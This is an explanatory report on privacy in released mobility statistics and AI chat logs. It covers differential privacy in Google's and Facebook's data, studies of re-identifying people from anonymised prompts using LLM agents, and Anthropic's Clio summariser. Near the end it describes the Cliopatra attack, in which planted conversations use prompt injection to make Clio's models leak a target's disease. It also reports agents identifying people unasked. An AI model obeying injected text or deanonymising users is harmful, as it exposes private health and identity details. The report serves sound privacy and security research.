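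Facebook's privacy guarantee has two gaps. First, Facebook left out regions with fewer than 300 qualifying people. Damien Desfontaines, who writes as Ted and helped write Google's description of its own reports, notes in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* that this check does not appear to have been differentially private. If a region had exactly 300 such people, an attacker who knew about 299 of them could tell from the region's presence on the map that Facebook had counted one more. Second, Facebook divided its noisy totals by the exact number of people in the region. The gaps are of little use to anyone who doesn't already know nearly everything about a region, but they mean the true ε is not quite 2.

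### How Google built its reports

Google's Community Mobility Reports covered users who had turned on Location History, a setting that is off by default. For each day, Google calculated three kinds of figure at each of three geographic levels: the country, a large subdivision such as a US state, and a smaller area such as a US county.

For public places, Google counted how many different users visited each of seven categories: retail, recreation, eateries, groceries, pharmacies, transit and parks. Someone who went to the park three times in a day counted once. One person could appear in several counts, so Google set a limit of four per geographic level per day. Aktay and colleagues give the example of someone who visits all seven categories in two neighbouring countries in one day, and so belongs in 14 national counts. Google would choose four of these at random and ignore the other 10. The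 limit reduces accuracy only slightly, because 99% of US users averaged three or fewer county-level counts a day.

For workplaces, Google counted the users who spent more than an hour at work and grouped them by where they lived. Each person could contribute to only one workplace count per level.

Time at home is an average, so adding noise to it takes more care. Google first subtracts 12 from the number of hours each person spent at home, so each person adds between −12 and 12 to the area's total and can change it by at most 12. Without the subtraction, one person could change the total by 24, and the noise on it would have to be twice as large. Google then adds noise separately to the total and to the number of people, divides the noisy total by the noisy count, and adds the 12 back. In a county with 10,000 users who average 18 hours at home, the noise typically moves the average by about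 a minute.

The ε values below come from Aktay and colleagues' description of the first version of the reports.

| Figure | ε, country | ε, state | ε, county | Most figures per person at each level | Daily ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to public places | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 4 | 1.76 |
| Time at home | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Workplaces | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.44 |
| All figures | | | | | 2.64 |

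Google then compared each noisy figure with a baseline, the median for the same day of the week between 3 January and 6 February 2020. If the noisy park counts for the five Fridays in that period were 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020, the baseline would be 1,000. The report would then show a noisy count of 430 on a Friday in late March as a 57% fall.

Google did not publish figures for areas smaller than 3 square kilometres unless it could merge them with other areas. It also discarded figures with a count below 100 users, and it applied this cut-off after it added noise, which avoided the gap in Facebook's rule. For homes, workplaces, transit and parks, it withheld any percentage that had a 5% or greater chance of being wrong by more than 10 points. This last rule protects readers from bad statistics more than it protects users.

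### What a daily ε of 2.64 covers

An ε can be converted into a limit on how sure an attacker can become. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds after seeing the published figures equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by how much more likely those figures are if the person's data went into them. Differential privacy caps that multiplier at e^ε. If π is the attacker's final probability, and the attacker began at even odds, then

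π/(1 − π) ≤ e^ε, and therefore π ≤ e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

With ε = 2.64, an attacker who starts with no idea whether Google's dataset includes your data from a given Tuesday can become at most 93% sure.

The privacy guarantee applies to each day's figures separately. Each day has its own ε of 2.64, and these add up for anyone who appears every day, reaching 79.2 over a 30-day month and about 964 over a year. With ε at 79, the limit on an attacker's certainty is so close to 100% that it rules nothing out. Aktay and colleagues give the daily totals but do not add them up over time. Ted also gives 2.64 as the total for one person's day, and adds that later changes to Google's method used a further amount, which Google has not quantified exactly.

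An attacker would be much less certain of finding someone in a month of Google's reports than the formal limit allows. Suppose the attacker wants to know whether a certain woman is in the workplace data. She goes to work on 20 days that month, each time adding 1 to a county, a state and a national count. The combined ε for those 60 counts is 20 × 0.44 = 8.8, which allows 99.98% certainty. But even an attacker who had the 60 noisy counts, which Google never published, and knew the exact number of other people in each would be right only about 72% of the time with the best possible statistical test. The formal limit is higher because it allows for the most revealing noise in all 60 counts at once, which practically never happens.

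A real attacker would do worse, because Google published percentages and nobody outside the company knows exactly how many other people went to work. A successful attack would also reveal only that the woman has a job and uses Location History.

Nobody appears to have tested a realistic attack on these reports. Guan and colleagues' attack detects people in hourly counts for individual phone towers, and it relies on knowing where the areas in a table lie relative to each other. Google's reports grouped places by type instead. Guan and colleagues say the risk in that setting is unknown and leave it to future research.

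### The 16% claim

The best-known dispute over Google's mobility data concerns a different dataset. *Hierarchical organization of urban mobility and its connection with city livability* (Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho et al., 2019) used trips made in 2016 by more than 300 million Google users to compare how cities are organised. Several of the researchers worked at Google. Google divided the map into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and counted how many different users travelled from one cell to another each week. It added Laplace noise with a scale of 1/0.66, or about 1.5, to each count and removed routes with a noisy count below 100.

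The paper describes the result as differentially private with ε = 0.66 and δ = 2.1 × 10⁻²⁹. This δ is the probability of publishing a route that only one person took. For that to happen, the noise would have to raise a count of 1 to at least 100, which has probability ½e^(−0.66 × 99).

Bassolas and colleagues called this protection "very strong". They said an attacker trying to tell whether a user was in the dataset could improve on a random guess by at most about 16%. In the formula above, ε = 0.66 makes e^ε about 1.93, so the attacker would be right at most 1.93/2.93, or 65.9%, of the time. That is 16 percentage points better than the 50% expected from a random guess.

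That calculation is correct for a single count. But most people take more than one route in a week, and the 2019 paper does not specify what the ε of 0.66 covered. *On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice* (Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye, 2022) points out that the 16% limit on detecting a user holds only if each user contributes a single trip.

The published results make it very unlikely that each person contributed only one trip. The data for Atlanta, a metropolitan area of about 5 million people, contained 46,333 routes with at least 100 users each. At one trip per person, those routes would have required at least 4.6 million people, nearly the whole population, but only about two-thirds of American phone users had Google Maps as their main navigation app.

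### Testing the claim

Houssiau and colleagues did not have Google's data, so they used a phone operator's records. They identified the antenna each phone used most in each hour and treated a change of antenna from one hour to the next as a trip. They then built weekly counts using Google's method, with the same noise and cut-off.

Their attacker has everyone else's records and knows which trips the target made. The attacker subtracts everyone else's trips from the published counts, which leaves only noise, plus 1 on each of the target's routes if the target is in the data. The attacker then uses a standard statistical test to judge whether the target is more likely to be in the data or not. The researchers ran this attack 10,000 times for each number of trips from 0 to 70.

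With three distinct trips, the attacker was right 70.5% of the time, already above the supposed maximum of 65.9%. One of the researchers found 39 trips in a typical week of his own Google Maps history. Of these, 32 were distinct, enough for an attacker to be 95.4% certain that he was in the data.

These results depend almost entirely on the noise and the number of trips, because the attacker knows everybody else's data exactly. It therefore matters little that the records came from a phone operator. A calculation from the noise alone gives almost the same answer, between 95% and 96% for 32 trips, if all 32 routes pass the cut-off. The real release would have omitted a route with only a few dozen users that week, so someone with unusual destinations would have had fewer than 32 routes published.

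Houssiau and colleagues also estimated the total privacy loss. They assumed that nobody makes more than 70 distinct trips a week, which gives a weekly ε of 70 × 0.66 = 46.2 and a total of 52 × 46.2 = 2,402.4 for a year of weekly releases. However, Google's published accounts of the dataset describe no cap on the number of routes one person could contribute to, and without a cap there is no privacy guarantee for a person's whole week.

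This attack did not target the Community Mobility Reports, and its results can't be applied to them because Google capped each person's contributions to those reports and added three to six times as much noise to each count.

The same method did protect another pandemic release. From 2020, Google gave selected researchers its COVID-19 Aggregated Mobility Research Dataset, which contained weekly flows of people between small areas around the world. *Mobility data shows effectiveness of control strategies for COVID-19* (Berman, Algar and colleagues, 2023) used it to model how the virus might spread between towns in Western Australia, and reports the same ε, δ and cut-off of 100 as in the 2016 trip data. *Quantifying the heterogeneous impact of lockdown policies on different socioeconomic classes* (Valgañón, Useche and colleagues, 2023) gives the same values for its data on three Colombian cities.

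| | Community Mobility Reports | 2016 trip data | Pandemic research dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one count covers | Users in an area who visited one type of place in a day | Users who went from one cell to another in a week | Users who went from one cell to another in a week |
| Area | Countries, states and counties | Cells of about 1.27 km² | Cells of about 5 km² |
| Scale of the noise on each count | 4.55 or 9.09 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
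| Cap on one person's counts | 4 for places and 1 for work, per level per day | None described | None described |
| What the stated ε covers | One person's day | One route in one week | One route in one week |
| Who received it | Anyone | A research team that included Google staff | Selected researchers |

By the critics' arithmetic, the 97 weeks of data that Berman and colleagues had amount to an ε of nearly 4,500 for one person, although the larger cells would have merged many routes. Google also divided every flow by a secret constant, so researchers saw only relative sizes. This probably hid less than it seems to, because a researcher could estimate the constant from the smallest published flows, which must represent about 100 users.

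The cut-off of 100 removed much more. In sparsely populated Western Australia, the data could show no travel between two towns one week and a large jump the next, so Berman and colleagues had to smooth the series before using it. Trips that few people make are the most revealing, and the cut-off hid most of them.

Google protected this dataset with rules for its recipients as well as with noise. FPF's *Google*, the text of a Future of Privacy Forum award for the company's pandemic data-sharing, says that recipients needed a record of published work on public health or infectious disease. They had to sign contracts limiting their use of the data, and Google reviewed their papers before publication, partly to check that nobody had combined datasets in a way that might identify users.

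### The reply from Google's side

In their reply to the critique, Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues (2022) said that the ε of 0.66 covers whether a person travelled from A to B in a given week. They agreed that the 16% figure does not hold for the dataset as a whole and that they should have been more specific.

They disputed the critics' estimate of the danger, writing that Google counts repeated trips on a route only once a week and uses cells rather than exact locations, so 39 trips would probably make fewer than 39 contributions. They also called an attacker with perfect knowledge of the dataset unrealistic and stood by their description of the data as "anonymous for all practical purposes".

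The objection about repeated trips carries little weight because Houssiau and colleagues had already removed them, reducing 39 trips to 32. The point about cells is fair, since several shops in one cell count as a single destination, and the researcher's true number of routes was therefore probably below 32. But it would have to be much lower to change the result. By the same calculation from the noise, an attacker would still be right about 90% of the time with 18 routes.

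Their stronger argument is that only Google could run this test on the real data. The test requires the exact number of other users on each of the target's routes, which only Google has, and Google has the target's records anyway. Houssiau and colleagues call the attacker "very strong and probably not realistic" when a company shares aggregates with trusted researchers, but they used it because Bassolas and colleagues had used it to arrive at 16%. It seems fair for critics to assume an all-knowing attacker when they check a figure that a company advertised as protection against one.

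An ordinary attacker would have to estimate how many other people took each route. Suppose about 400 people make a certain trip each week, and the number varies by chance by 20 or so. One extra person would be hard to detect amid that variation, and Google's noise, with a standard deviation of about 2, adds little to it. An attacker who knew all 32 of the target's routes, but could predict each count only to within about 20, would be right about 56% of the time. The number of people on each surviving route protects the target from this attacker far more than the differential privacy does. Guan and colleagues had much more success because they attacked counts close to zero.

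The risk also depends on what the attacker would learn. Knowing that someone is among 300 million Google users is almost worthless. A specific trip, such as one from home to a clinic, could be sensitive, and the guarantee of 0.66 does cover that trip for a single week. But many sensitive trips are regular. A patient who takes the same route to dialysis every week for a year appears in 52 counts, and the all-knowing attacker could detect that pattern about 98% of the time. The original 16% claim was most misleading for people like this, whose repeated visits reveal more about them than any single visit.

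Gadotti and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, most organisations have used differential privacy in ways that cannot rule out every attack, even in theory. They add that this doesn't make such systems vulnerable in practice, and that a growing body of research suggests adding noise can balance privacy and usefulness well even when the formal guarantee is weak.

### Has anyone been identified?

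No one is publicly known to have re-identified a person from any of these pandemic releases. The closest example is an attack by Houssiau and colleagues, but it used a simulated release built from other data, and one of the researchers estimated how exposed he would have been.

The absence of known cases of re-identification is only modest evidence of safety. An attacker who worked out that a neighbour was in a dataset would have no reason to announce it, and the company would have no way to notice, because the attacker needs only a downloaded file and a computer. The Community Mobility Reports offer better evidence because they contain so little, only a few percentages a day for each area, calculated from noisy counts of at least 100 people. The safety of the more detailed research dataset depended more on the honesty of its recipients.

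Google claims that it made no personally identifiable information available "at any point", and nothing published so far contradicts this. FPF wrote that differential privacy gave mathematical assurance that nobody could manually inspect or re-identify any individual's data, but it gives no such assurance about inspection, because Google still had the original records.

Google stopped updating the reports on 15 October 2022 but has left all the earlier figures online. Nobody can add noise to copies that people have already downloaded, so a future attacker could compare them with whatever is known by then about a person's movements in 2020.

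## Can a person be identified from prompts with the name removed?

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million web searches for researchers to study. It had replaced the names of some 658,000 users with numbers. Within days, reporters at The New York Times identified user No. 4417749. Schneier (2006), in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*, quotes their account of the clues, which included searches for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for several people called Arnold, and for house sales in one subdivision. The clues led to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who recognised the searches as her own when a reporter read some of them to her.

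AOL withdrew the file, but copies still circulate. In an apology reprinted on the technology blog TechCrunch (Arrington, 2006), the company conceded that searches can contain personal details, although it had supplied none itself.

The data were only pseudonymised, with a code replacing each name, so the reporters had three months of one person's searches already linked together. Identifying someone from short texts usually requires linking several texts to one author and then putting a name to that author. A chatbot company could make linking harder by deleting the codes as well as the names, so that nothing marks two conversations as coming from the same user.

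### Linking conversations to one author

Some services pass their customers' prompts to an AI company after removing the account details and internet address, so the company receives only the text. But the company may still hold conversations from when the same person used an ordinary account. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a company could match the new conversations to the old ones.

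They used two collections of real conversations and kept only what the users wrote. WildChat covers general chatbot use, and SWE-Chat covers programmers working with AI coding agents. They removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and project names from the programmers' prompts. They then treated the most recent quarter of each collection as anonymous and drew the company's records from the rest.

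The main attack uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from texts so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For each anonymous conversation, the attacker finds the known conversation with the most similar list and guesses that both have the same author. If the match is too weak, the attacker concludes that the author isn't one of the known authors.

The attacker needs that option because many customers of such a service will never have had an account. Pham and colleagues count a known user as re-identified if the attack correctly links at least one of that person's conversations. The false acceptance rate is the share of strangers for whom the attack wrongly links at least one conversation to a known user. The results below are for an allowed false acceptance rate of 10%.

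| | WildChat | SWE-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the collection | 25,357 | 146 |
| Conversations per user, on average | 7 | 27 |
| Median words per conversation | 45 | 58 |
| Known users in the test | About 500 to 1,500 | About 30 |
| Known users re-identified | Up to about 10% | About 50–75% |
| Same figure for random guessing | At most 1% | At most 5% |

Thirty people is a very small sample. If the attack identifies 15 of them, the true rate among similar programmers could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 67%, which is still far better than guessing.

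Several factors probably made the programmers easier to link. They had about four times as many conversations each, and the attack needs only one success per person. If each anonymous conversation independently had a 5% chance of being linked correctly, the attack would find about 10% of people with two such conversations and 30% of people with seven. Those counts are roughly a quarter of the average user's total in WildChat and SWE-Chat, respectively. The attacker also had far fewer programmers to choose from than WildChat users.

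Programmers also tend to return to the same project for weeks, so their conversations share a subject even after the project's name is removed. When a SWE-Chat conversation had no username, Pham and colleagues used the project as the identity, provided it had only one known user. In those cases the attack may have matched conversations by project more than by person.

A false acceptance rate of 10% is high for anyone who wants to act on the result. If 500 of 1,000 anonymous customers once had accounts, the attack at the WildChat rate would correctly link 50 of those 500 and wrongly link 50 of the other 500, so at best about half of its links would be correct. At the SWE-Chat rates, it would correctly link 250 to 375 people and still wrongly link 50, so at best 83% to 88% of its links would be correct.

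The attack worked less well with older records, but still much better than guessing. Larger records did not necessarily improve it, because they also added more people who could be mistaken for the target.

Pham and colleagues tested three defences, and none substantially reduced the share of people re-identified. One tool rewrites prompts towards the same formal style. Another replaces names with placeholders and removes emoji, catchphrases and odd punctuation. The third defence adds a decoy message designed to make the re-identification software misclassify the topic. One reason they helped so little is that a defence has to work on every conversation a person has, since a single correct link counts as a success. Another is that rewriting has to preserve the request, so a programmer's question about an obscure database error still describes that error when it is put into more formal English.

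The researchers also tested a rewriting method with a differential privacy guarantee, which randomly replaces each word with an ε of 100 per word. For a 58-word conversation, the total ε is 5,800, which is too high for the guarantee to offer any practical protection. Even with such a weak guarantee, the method made the conversations unintelligible, but the attack still re-identified roughly 40–50% of the programmers.

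More text makes linking much easier. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and tried to find each person's later part among 10,000 candidates. They used embeddings to shortlist candidates and language models to choose among them and rank the choices. When they set the attack so that 99% of its matches were correct, it found about a third of the users. Another test used only what people had written about films. With 90% of matches correct, the attack found 3% of people who had mentioned just one film in both sets of comments and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

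Those Reddit users had often written hundreds of comments, while the conversations Pham and colleagues studied were much shorter. Pham and colleagues also asked language models to choose among the most likely matches, but so far this has not worked better than the simpler methods.

A company with no older records at all could still sort anonymous conversations into groups by author. Pham and colleagues score the result with a measure called BCubed F. For any one conversation, precision is the share of its group that comes from the same author, and recall is the share of that author's conversations that ended up in the group. If P and R are the averages of precision and recall over all conversations, then

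F = 2PR/(P + R).

The sorting scored about 0.45 to 0.6 on SWE-Chat and 0.4 to 0.5 on WildChat, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for crude alternatives such as putting every conversation in its own group. A score of 0.5 could mean that half the conversations in a typical group are by the same author and that the group is missing half of that author's conversations. The sorting links conversations much less reliably than AOL's user numbers did, but it restores some of the links that a company breaks by deleting its user codes.

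### Putting a name to a transcript

On 4 December 2025, Anthropic redacted some identifying details from 1,250 interviews and published them. In these interviews, an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists, which all opened with the interviewer asking about a recent research project. In 24 of them, the scientist talked about published work. Li gave these 24 to an AI agent, a language model that can search the web and decide what to look up next, and asked it to find publications that matched the description.

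The agent reported very high confidence in seven cases. Li compared those transcripts with the publications in detail and accepted six of the matches. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Finding a paper doesn't always identify the interviewee, because a paper can have many authors, but some of the matches were theses or dissertations, which have only one author.

Lermen and colleagues ran a different agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11 people and refused or gave up on the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the 11 names correct. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, also confirmed the identities of six scientists. None of the teams published the names, so the overlap between their lists is unknown. The teams had no answer key, so they judged each match by how well the transcript fitted the public record.

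Li told Anthropic about the problem the day after the release. The company replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that it regarded the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But in the interviews with the general workforce, the AI interviewer had told people that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them, so they could reasonably have expected to stay anonymous.

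Researchers can test re-identification on people who have already identified themselves, because their real names are known. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and had a language model remove names, links and other direct identifiers. Their agent then correctly named 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. These users had never tried to hide who they were, and the researchers say they are much easier to identify than most users of pseudonyms.

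In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) returned to the Anthropic interviews and searched for all 1,250 participants. In the first pass, an agent gave high-confidence answers for 124 interviews, but for 60 of those it had only found Anthropic's dataset on the web. Wen and Li then repeated the search, accepting a match only if the agent named the same person in at least three of four runs, with high confidence in at least two. They found 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews, with the highest rate among scientists. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than a match to a known identity, because an agent can repeat the same mistake in every run.

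Wen and Li therefore also built 822 artificial interviews about real people. They chose people who had held public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and collected facts from the web pages those people had linked to. A language model then used each person's facts to write an interview about AI at work, leaving out names. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. Wen and Li tested 15 configurations of various AI models on the artificial interviews, and the best five identified 47% to 48% of the people.

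### Why the rates are so far apart

The people in the two sets had very different public profiles. The 822 included 128 journalists, 121 filmmakers, 101 founders or chief executives, 74 professors and 45 actors. Many were prominent enough for a model to have information about them from its training. With web search switched off, three of the models still identified 15% to 28% of the people using that information.

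The artificial interviews also contained facts that were certain to be online. Wen and Li told the model to include as many of the collected facts as it naturally could, and about half appeared in the text. An accountant in the real dataset might have described her job in as much detail without any of it being online.

Part of the gap comes from the method, so 3.4% may be too low. Wen and Li searched for the real participants mostly with GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and counted only matches that recurred across repeated runs. In the artificial interviews, an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere among the agent's candidates. Stronger models might well find more of the real participants.

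Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a list of candidates identifies nobody if the attacker can't tell which name is right. The agents also rated their confidence in each name, which would help an attacker pick out the correct ones. For the six strongest configurations with web search, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those proposed with high or very high confidence. An attacker could run such an agent on thousands of transcripts and keep only the high-confidence names, most of which would be right.

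Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence ratings were less reliable. Its answers were correct 44% of the time when it reported high confidence and 97% of the time when it reported very high confidence.

These ratings are probably less reliable for real transcripts. Everyone in the artificial set could in principle be found online, but some people in real transcripts may have no public profile, and for them the agent can only abstain or name the wrong person. Repeated runs also suggest lower reliability. When Wen and Li reran 72 real interviews for which the agent had named an individual, only 42 gave a consistent result, though the smaller model may account for some of the inconsistency.

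Wrong answers can harm people who were never in the data. In the artificial interviews, agents sometimes came across the right person in their search results but settled on somebody else. In 82% of those cases, they named a specific individual who had nothing to do with the interview.

### What removing names achieves

Wen and Li also tested whether editing the transcripts would stop the agents. They used 143 artificial interviews that at least one agent had already solved, so the percentages below apply to people who were already identifiable.

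| Change to the transcript | Characters changed | Identified, average of 12 configurations | Identified, best configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masking names | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masking names and paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Removing passages that a trained model marked as risky | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replacing personal facts with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

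Masking software looks for the names of people, places and organisations and blanks them out. Masking is common before a dataset is released, but here the best configuration could still identify 85% of the people afterwards. Most of the clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a type of project and a number of years, which masking software isn't designed to remove.

Adding false facts worked better, and stopped every agent from identifying the person in 44 of the 143 interviews. However, some models detected the contradictions and classified them as transcription errors. False facts also make a dataset less useful to honest researchers. The more selective approach was to train a small model on records of earlier attacks so that it could recognize which passages had revealed people's identities. This worked about as well as adding false facts, without inventing anything,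 but the best agent still identified more than half of the people.

Wen and Li also instructed the agents not to identify anyone, which reduced the average to 21.6%, the lowest figure in the study. But an attacker writes the agent's instructions, so the rule protects people only if the company that runs the model enforces it. In 37% of the cases where an agent withheld a name, the name had appeared in its search results.

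Agents can also identify people when nobody has asked them to. Ko and colleagues gave agents two small tables of invented records with one person in common and asked an ordinary business question that required both tables. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 14 to 16 of 20 cases, depending on the type of data, and GPT-5 did so in 0 to 5. Each table had only ten records, so this was far easier than searching a usage log. Still, a company that lets an agent analyse its logs could receive identifications it did not want.

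A federal court has given some weight to the removal of names. *When Chats Become Evidence* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that on 5 January 2026, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a federal judge upheld orders for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, the judge found that the limit on the number of logs, the removal of identifying details, and an existing protective order adequately protected users' privacy. Given how well agents can identify people whose names are masked, the protective order probably protects those users more than the masking does.

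### From these samples to an ordinary user

Ko and colleagues have come closest to testing the whole process on a chatbot log. They had a language model select 30 sessions relevant to privacy from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions, leaving out those mainly about debugging or grammar. They masked names, email addresses and file paths, then gave all 30 conversations to an agent with web search. It correctly named one person. The user's location, employer, research topic and publications narrowed the candidates to a few people, and the timing of events mentioned in the chats matched only one public career history.

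The researchers could confirm the name because those logs came from their own group, which had at most 12 possible users. One success in 30 conversations does not mean a risk of 3%, because the researchers had selected the conversations for their personal content and nobody knows how many people wrote them. The person also had a public research career, like the scientists in Anthropic's interviews. For most of the other conversations, the agent narrowed the writer down only to a broad group of people.

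The same team chose 40 users from AOL's file who had each made more than 200 searches and repeatedly searched for the same places, jobs or interests. After excluding anyone who had searched for their own name, the team could confirm the agent's answer for 10 of the 40. That rate is high for people who had only used a search engine, but the researchers had picked long histories that were likely to be revealing.

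One reason to expect lower re-identification rates for a single ordinary conversation is that it contains less text. In Wen and Li's artificial interviews, the interviewee speaks about 800 words, all about a working life. The median WildChat user writes 45 words per conversation, often about nothing personal. At that length, it takes about 18 conversations to match the word count of one interview, which a daily user could pass within weeks. The protection therefore depends heavily on whether the conversations stay separate. If a company keeps a code for each user, or an attacker can link enough of the conversations by their content, one revealing conversation can show who wrote all the others, including any about health, debts or divorce.

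None of these studies gives a re-identification rate for the general public. WildChat is the broadest sample, but Pham and colleagues used it only to test linking and never tried to name anyone. The studies that did name people drew mostly on scientists, professionals with public careers, and people who had published their own identities. Someone who discusses their research with a chatbot and also publishes it has good reason to worry about a leaked log, but a web search may find nothing to match the prompts of someone with little public presence.

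But the agents in these studies could use only the public web and their training data. A colleague or former partner who read the same log would know things that aren't online, and might recognise the person from one story about a broken boiler and a custody hearing. Low re-identification rates in these tests would not rule this out, because none of the studies included an attacker who knew the target personally.

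## Do summaries of many conversations reveal what one person wrote?

The agents that identified people from interviews and chat logs had whole transcripts. Developers who report on how people use their chatbots usually publish far less, typically a short description of each group of similar conversations and the group's size. The best-documented tool for producing such descriptions is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot, Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio* how the tool turns a million conversations into thousands of short descriptions without anyone reading the originals.

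### How Clio works

Suppose a beekeeper in a small village asks Claude whether his new blood pressure tablets could be making him dizzy. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, his conversation goes through five steps.

1. A small language model summarises the conversation in at most two sentences. Its instructions forbid names, places, phone numbers and all other proper nouns. The result might be "The user asked whether a medicine could cause dizziness."
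2. Software converts each summary into an embedding and sorts the embeddings with a standard method, k-means. This places a chosen number of centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. The beekeeper ends up among other people asking about side effects.
3. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
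4. A larger model reads 50 random summaries from the group, along with 50 similar ones from outside it for contrast. It writes a title of up to ten words and a two-sentence description, again with instructions to leave out private information.
5. A model audits the description on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the description could single out an individual or a small group, and a 3 means it might narrow the writer down to a few thousand people. Clio removes anything below 3.

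Analysts see only the surviving descriptions and the size of each group. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off the minimum group size and the audit, and authorised staff can trace results back to accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues say they don't offer a formal guarantee such as differential privacy or k-anonymity because both are difficult to apply to rich written descriptions. They rely instead on several imperfect layers of protection and expect that if one misses a private detail, another will probably catch it.

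The minimum group size resembles k-anonymity but protects people less. In k-anonymous data, the members of a group match on every attribute an outsider might know. The members of a Clio group share only a topic, and each summary may contain details that appear in none of the others. A minimum size does not keep one person's details out of the group's description, so Clio depends on language models following their instructions to leave them out.

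### What leaks by accident

A tool can protect privacy by producing vague or wrong descriptions, so Tamkin and colleagues also checked Clio's accuracy. They had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. It got 84% right on a similar set about harmful subjects.

To test privacy, an auditing model rated material from 5,000 real conversations at three stages: the raw conversations, their summaries, and the descriptions of groups of conversations. Private information included even details that pointed to a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. About 10% of the raw conversations contained such information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. Almost all the group descriptions scored 5, the most private rating, and the rest scored 4.

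That is a good result from a fairly small test. Tamkin and colleagues assume 100 conversations per group when they estimate running costs, and at that size 5,000 conversations would make 50 groups. Even with no leaks found in 50 descriptions, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 6%. An appendix lists 25,000 conversations for the privacy tests, which would make 250 groups and lower that limit to about 1%.

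The test also relied on the auditing model's judgment of what looks private. Tamkin and colleagues had checked the auditor on 1,237 descriptions, about half of which contained private details they had made up and inserted, and it classified 98% correctly. This is good evidence that the auditor can spot a name or an address, but weaker evidence that it can spot a description with no obvious identifier from which someone who knows the beekeeper would still recognize them.

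*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested a cruder tool that describes each group of conversations by quoting from it. Mehta put traceable strings called canaries, many of them invented email addresses or phone numbers, into about 60% of 3,000 artificial conversations. Software then sorted the conversations into 54 groups. Canaries were present in 52 of the groups, and 50 of those had a canary in their published description. Each description quoted so few conversations that only 51 of the 1,835 canaries leaked, so any one person's risk was below 3% even though nearly every description exposed someone.

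Mehta then withheld groups of fewer than 25 conversations and deleted anything in the descriptions that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or canary. After that, no canary leaked. The deletion probably prevented most of the leaks, since all 32 remaining groups still contained canaries. But it had an unrealistic advantage, because Mehta had included the canaries' own patterns in the deletion list. Mehta acknowledges that such a filter would miss a phrase that identifies someone by town, job and the date of a post.

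Mehta's 96% shows that a minimum group size offers little protection when descriptions include members' own words, which is why paraphrasing matters. Clio's models are supposed to paraphrase, so the figure is not an estimate of how often Clio leaks.

### An attacker who fills the group

Neither of these tests included an attacker trying to make the system leak. Annamalai and colleagues tested one who plants 49 conversations in a group that needs 50. Their attack, Cliopatra, is designed to reveal whether someone else joined the group and what that person wrote.

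The attacker starts with a few facts about the target and writes conversations that resemble what the target probably wrote, so that Clio groups them with the target's conversation. The planted conversations also contain text that Clio's models process as instructions, a technique called prompt injection. These instructions steer the published description towards the one conversation in the group that the attacker didn't write.

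Annamalai and colleagues attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They gave it 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and one artificial medical conversation that mentioned a person's age, gender, symptoms and disease. The attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease. They repeated this for 100 artificial targets, drawn from a database covering 47 diseases. They also ran the copy with four families of language models, because Clio's design could work with any of them.

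As a baseline, a language model guessed the disease from the attacker's prior knowledge alone and was right 22% of the time.

| | Claude | LLaMA | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries that still contained the disease | 49% | 51% | 39% | 73% |
| Targets grouped with the planted conversations | 43% | 52% | 46% | 89% |
| Diseases correctly inferred (baseline 22%) | 39% | 42% | 44% | 81% |
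| Targets for whom a cautious attacker made a guess | 17% | 20% | 19% | 65% |
| Cautious guesses that were correct | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The 39% for Claude, the family Anthropic designed Clio around, includes some lucky guesses, because this attacker had to name a disease for every target. The cautious attacker guessed only when a published description matched the target and named a disease, and got just one of 121 guesses wrong across the four model families. With Claude models, it learned the disease of 17 people out of 100 and could be nearly certain of each one. That makes the leak more serious than a modest improvement in average accuracy would be.

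About half of the Claude summaries still contained the disease, even though the model's instructions forbade personal information. Tamkin and colleagues had found private information in only 1.5% of summaries, but Anthropic's scale counts a disease or an age as private only if it helps narrow the writer down to a small group. The attack also targeted only medical conversations, and most conversations with Claude are not medical.

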